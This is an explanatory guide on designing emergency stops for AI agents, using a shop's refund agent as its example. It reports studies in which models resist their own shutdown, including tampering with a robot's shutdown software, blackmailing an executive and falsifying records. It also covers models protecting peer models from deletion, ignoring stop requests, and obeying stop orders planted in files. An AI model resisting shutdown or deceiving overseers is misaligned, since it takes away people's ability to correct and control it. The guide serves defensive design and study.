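Palisade's next experiment used a stop that looked much more like the emergency stop on a machine. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes how, in February 2026, the group put a language model in control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model could see through the robot's camera and send it movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

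When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

Three in ten trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the results don't show that the model behaved better in the physical world than in simulation. But even one trial in which the model avoided shutdown would show that a physical button doesn't guarantee a stop.

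Pressing the button only sent a signal to software that was supposed to shut the robot down, and the model could change that software. If the button had physically broken the circuit to the dog's legs, as an emergency stop on a machine does, the model could not have kept the dog walking even if it saw someone press the button. The delay until the next action also gave the model a chance to respond, whereas a direct cut would have taken effect before it could.

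The shop could make the same mistake with the refund agent by mounting a red button on the supervisor's desk and connecting it to a program that runs under the agent's own account. The button would look like an emergency stop, but the agent could change what it does. To protect the stop, the shop has to keep the agent from changing anything between the trigger and the cutoff, whether the trigger is a mushroom-shaped button or an icon on a phone.

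### When the target is a person or another model

An agent that can't reach the mechanism may still influence the people who decide whether to use it. In an Anthropic study, researchers placed leading models in a simulated company that was about to decommission them. The models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs, according to Perez. Perez also cites a study by Yida Lu and colleagues in which AI agents doing financial work and facing dismissal falsified profit reports, destroyed the evidence and denied having done so.

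Such results may depend heavily on how researchers write the instructions. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a March 2026 study in which Google DeepMind researchers traced much of the earlier behaviour to instructions stressing the goal's importance. Without that language, the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers also found that businesses almost never use such language.

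Kahn's report mainly covered a study in which models protected one another. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses gave seven models jobs at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model's work or managing the files that contained the other model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. Nobody told the models to prevent this, and Song said the instructions didn't stress the importance of the task.

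All seven models showed what the researchers called peer preservation, meaning they resisted the shutdown of another model. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro saved another model from deletion in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing the task as unethical and asking for an appeals process for the other model. Some models also responded differently to their own shutdown when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when with another model.

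*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication from 2026, repeated part of the study on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed that the models protected others, and did so more when they had worked well together before. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got results different from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. Google may have changed the model between runs, so the 99.7% is best treated as a result for that model at the time of the original test.

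The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across the four models tested, the human got about as much protection as the AI. This is evidence against models being loyal to other AI systems in particular. They may be reluctant to harm any colleague, which is easier to sympathise with but would not make their inspections any more accurate.

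Confusion about priorities is a weaker explanation here than it was for the maths problems. The replication examined the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3. In 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and justified going against them. Most of Kimi K3's reasoning did the same. However, another AI model classified the reasoning, and written reasoning does not always fully explain why a model acted.

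For the shop, these results are another reason to keep the stop record out of reach of all its agents, not only the refund agent. The inspection before a reset also needs protection. If an AI model graded the refund agent's replays and was told that a poor grade would keep the agent stopped, it might grade too generously. A person could check a sample of the grades against the payment records, or the shop could avoid telling the grader what depends on the result.

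### Asking an agent to stop in the middle of its work

Most agents will receive ordinary requests to stop far more often than they will encounter a stop mechanism they can tamper with. *ShutdownMod*, an October 2026 study co-authored by Thornley, measures compliance with such requests. The researchers cut off a recording of an agent at work, add a request to stop, and present the result to a model as its own work so far, then record whether the model stops.

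The recordings came from three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to repair in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 of tasks carried out through text commands, and SWE-chat of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each, six kinds of request, ten points of interruption and seven models:

*3 × 50 × 6 × 10 × 7 = 63,000 evaluations*

The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget. Each carried a digital signature, and the model could request a signature check before stopping, postponing or refusing.

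Across all seven models, the failure rate was 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% in the developers' sessions and 0.8% in the software repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Its rate also depended on the wording of the request, and it ignored 18.2% of the plain requests to stop in the developers' sessions.

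These are low rates compared with those in the tests of interference, but they add up when one stop has to reach many agents. If each of 20 sub-agents had a 3.6% chance of ignoring a request, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would carry on is:

*1 − 0.964²⁰ ≈ 0.52*

Sub-agents that run on the same model would probably make similar mistakes, so the real chance could be lower, but it would still be far too high for an emergency stop.

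In most of the failures on the two benchmarks, the models silently issued the next command for the task instead of refusing or asking for more time. A supervisor who watched only for refusals would miss these failures. Some models did give reasons, such as that the request might not be real or that the work was nearly complete. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

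The rates slightly overstate resistance because some models accepted the request but chose "postpone" to express it. These cases made up 18.5% of the failures with a classified reason in the developers' sessions. The test also begins only when the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to request a stop would get a perfect score.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.94 on average once they included the request to stop. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use. SWE-chat's 1.4% is therefore the more believable figure for everyday work, at least in software development.

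### Real stop requests and false ones

The more readily an agent obeys requests to stop, the more easily a stranger can halt it with a false one. The *ShutdownMod* researchers tested this by planting an order from a supposed human overseer in files and database results that the models read during their work. There were 32 attempts on each model, with no signature to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them. The researchers had also sent real requests without signatures, so the two kinds of mistake can be compared, along with the results when models could check a signature:

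| Model (on Terminal-Bench 2) | Ignored a real request, no signature | Obeyed a planted request, no signature | Ignored a real request, signature available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 | 11.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 | 1.1% |
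| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 | 0.3% |

The models that ignored the most real requests were generally the hardest to fool. Suppose an agent can't tell real requests from false ones and obeys a share *s* of both. Its two error rates always add up to the same total:

*real requests ignored + false requests obeyed = (1 − s) + s = 100%*

Such an agent can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not do much better, with error rates that add up to about 85%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's add up to about 22%, which shows that a model can keep both rates fairly low without a signature. This comparison is rough because the real requests used six wordings, while the false ones used only the wording that models ignored least often when it was real.

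A signature gives the agent a better way to tell real requests from fake ones. With signatures available, six of the seven models ignored fewer real requests on Terminal-Bench 2, and Claude Fable 5's rate fell from 23% to zero. The signatures may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also named a trusted operator and reminded the models that they could check. Many of the models that doubted a request on Terminal-Bench 2 never checked the signature.

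A valid signature also did not guarantee that a model would stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. The signature only identified the requester, and the model still decided whether to stop.

The shop's stop record avoids the trade-off by taking that decision away from the model. A customer's email can't change the record, and the gateway enforces it whatever the model decides. A signature would still be useful for less urgent requests, such as asking the agent to finish its current refund and then pause.

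### Stopping the software around the model

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared asking an agent to stop with having its harness stop it. In the first version of the test, agents built on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, received a halt notice while checking the health of a server. None of the 40 agents stopped. Those that received the notice as a message in the conversation all mentioned it but still finished the job, typically running two or three more commands. None of the agents mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's results.

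Other models behaved differently on the same task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. An agent's willingness to stay away from a system did not predict whether it would stop once it had started. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs when a notice at login told automated agents to keep out, but it never stopped partway through the server check. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew at login in only 11 of 20 runs.

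Munirathinam then ran six models on a simulated task, with and without enforcement. In the enforced runs, the harness scanned every tool result for the halt notice and, if it appeared, ended the run before the model could take another turn.

| | Model decides whether to stop | Harness ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stopped | 28 of 120 (23%) | 120 of 120 |
| Actions after the notice | 195 | 0 |

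Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28 voluntary stops, while the other five models together stopped voluntarily in only 8 of 100 runs. The harness did not mistakenly stop any of the 60 runs without a notice.

The perfect score for enforcement is less impressive than it looks, as Munirathinam acknowledges, because the design guaranteed it. Once the harness detected the notice, the model had no further turn in which to resist. The result confirms that the software worked with six real models, but it would not apply to an agent running outside that harness. The test also gave the agents no chance to change the harness, and the robot dog case shows what can happen when they have one.

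Enforcement also does not by itself prevent false stops. Munirathinam's harness looked for the notice in text from the server, so anyone able to put the same text there could halt the agent every time. The harness would stop the agent on all 32 planted requests, which makes it even easier to fool than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shop's gateway should therefore rely on the stop record, which only authorised staff can change, and never on the material the agent reads.

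None of these experiments tested a latch or a reset. The runs ended when the agent stopped or carried on, so nobody learned whether a stopped agent would stay stopped when a scheduler restarted it, or whether it would try to influence the person holding the key. In *ShutdownMod*, even a reply accepting termination didn't establish that a process had shut down for good. The shop could test this itself by stopping a copy of the agent, letting several scheduled start times pass, and recording every attempt to act before a person resets it.

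### The newest models

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. *ShutdownMod* came closest by testing their predecessors, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its results may not apply to the newer models because training can change both a model's compliance with shutdown and its ability to interfere. OpenAI's newest models, for example, are much better at breaking into computer networks than GPT-5.6-Sol was.

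System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, are a natural place to look for updated results. The alignment chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings, deceiving users and unintended communication between agents. There is no heading on shutdown, though a test of it could appear under a broader one. Obeying a restriction is related to stopping, but an agent that stays out of a forbidden folder may still finish its task after someone tells it to stop. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini kept out at login but then carried on through every halt notice.

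A shop that changes the model behind its refund agent should therefore repeat its stop tests before using the new version. It should send the stop request at several points in a refund, because DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6% near the beginning of a recording to 6.1% near the end. It should also test the gateway separately, without asking the model to stop or relying on it to do so.
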